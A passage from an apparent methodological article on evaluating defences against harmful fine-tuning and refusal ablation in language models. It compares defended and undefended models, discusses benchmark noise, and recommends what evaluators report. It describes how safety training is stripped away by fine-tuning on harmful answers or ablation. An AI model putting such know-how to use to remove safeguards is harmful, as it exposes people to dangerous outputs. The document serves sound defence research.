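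Chen, Lu and colleagues report no general scores for an undefended model after the same harmful training, so it is unclear how much of the fall in SDD's scores comes from the defence. Training the defended model on ordinary chat data raised its scores slightly, to 49.1% on MMLU and 35.0% on OpenBookQA, which shows that fine-tuning doesn't always damage the model. The harmful data might still have damaged any model, since their theoretical analysis implies that fine-tuning on data of lower quality than general tasks require tends to reduce performance.

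Most of SDD's fall probably comes from the defence, because undefended models in other studies usually lost only a few points on multiple-choice tests. But those studies used different harmful answers and training procedures. The OpenBookQA score of 13.8% is also hard to interpret as a loss of knowledge, because guessing among the four options would score about 25%. It suggests that the model had become biased towards wrong options or that the scoring method lowered its score.

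### Giving an undefended model the same training

The effect of a defence is how many more points the defended model loses than an undefended one after identical training. If a defended model lost 20 points and an undefended one lost 15, the defence would account for only 5. The other 15 would come from the training, possibly because the harmful answers were badly written or very unlike the model's own. An evaluator who tested only the defended model would wrongly attribute all 20 points to the defence.

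Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, used this control in a larger comparison. They applied six defences, including SDD but not SEAM, to four open-weight chat models, then gave each defended model and its undefended counterpart the same harmful training. They measured harmfulness and general ability repeatedly during training. They counted an attack as successful only if the model complied with harmful requests and kept its general ability, which excluded models that complied but could no longer write coherently.

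Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs with defended models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defences made almost no difference to the final harmfulness after the most intensive training. The six defended versions scored between 0.515 and 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

General ability sometimes fell and sometimes rose. One defence, Vaccine, trains a model to keep refusing while random-looking disturbances alter its internal calculations. In a Llama 2 model with this defence, the general ability score rose from 45.1% to 53.7% during harmful training. Installing the defence had plausibly made the model worse at choosing an answer letter, and further training partly undid that. The model is unlikely to have learned much general knowledge from harmful answers.

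Installing a defence can also reduce a model's ability as much as the attack does. Zephyr 7B scored 66.4% as released, with no defence. With CTRAP, a defence meant to make the model collapse under harmful training, it scored 57.4% before the attack, a loss of 9 points, and 50.1% after it, a loss of another 7. With VAA, which trains refusals to withstand changes to the model's weights, it lost 24 points before the attack and 5 during it. VAA kept harmfulness low on Zephyr throughout, but a developer using it would have to release a much less capable model.

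These ability scores are fairly imprecise. Each is based on 600 multiple-choice questions, which gives it a standard error of about 2 points. Each condition had only one run, and the researchers had used the same questions to choose the settings for four of the defences. The larger changes are probably real, but a difference of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence of a real change. As in the SEAM experiments, the tests didn't require the models to write, so even the undefended models may be more damaged than their scores suggest.

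A control matters just as much when a defence is meant to make written answers wrong. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to give fluent but incorrect answers to dangerous questions after someone removes their refusals by ablation. In the seven models that met his criteria, a judge found fatal errors in 51% to 90% of these answers, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same ablation. In the model with the smallest difference, the undefended version must have made fatal errors in at least 24% of its answers. Without the undefended models as a control, Russinovich would have counted those errors as an effect of the defence.

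The method's false answers have to look like the attacked model's true ones, so the model writes them itself. This keeps the training text close to the model's normal output.

Zloczower and colleagues used the same dataset for every attack, so none of their comparisons varied who wrote the harmful answers. This makes the comparison between defended and undefended models fair, but the size of the losses may be specific to that dataset. Wang's group tested SEAM on categories of harm left out of the defence's training, but took them from the same collection as the other categories, so the examples had new subjects but probably much the same style. It is therefore unknown how much either study's results would change with answers from another source.

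### What to report about the answers

An evaluator should state who or what wrote the compliant answers. If the target model wrote them, the evaluator should also state whether this happened before or during training, and whether anyone filtered or edited them. Calling the answers "synthetic" isn't enough, because the word covers both the target's own text and text from a much weaker model.

The evaluator should also report the average length of the answers and their average per-token loss under the target model before training. Readers could then compare that loss with the loss on the model's own answers to harmless questions. Some developers have good reason to withhold removal data and details of their methods, as OpenAI and Lermen's group did, but they could still publish these averages, which contain no harmful content and would reveal little about how to repeat the training.

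The quality of the answers needs a separate description. For dangerous subjects, an expert may have to check a sample privately and report only the error rate.

Kumar's study lacks the most useful control, a second copy of the model trained on the same author's answers to harmless questions. Evaluators should give both copies and the original harmless tests that require written answers, sustained reasoning and tool use, and report the refusal rate beside the scores. An evaluator who tries several sources of answers should report the results for all of them and base the risk estimate on the most capable model that no longer refuses. If there is only one source, it is better to treat the measured score as a lower bound on what the model could do without its refusals.
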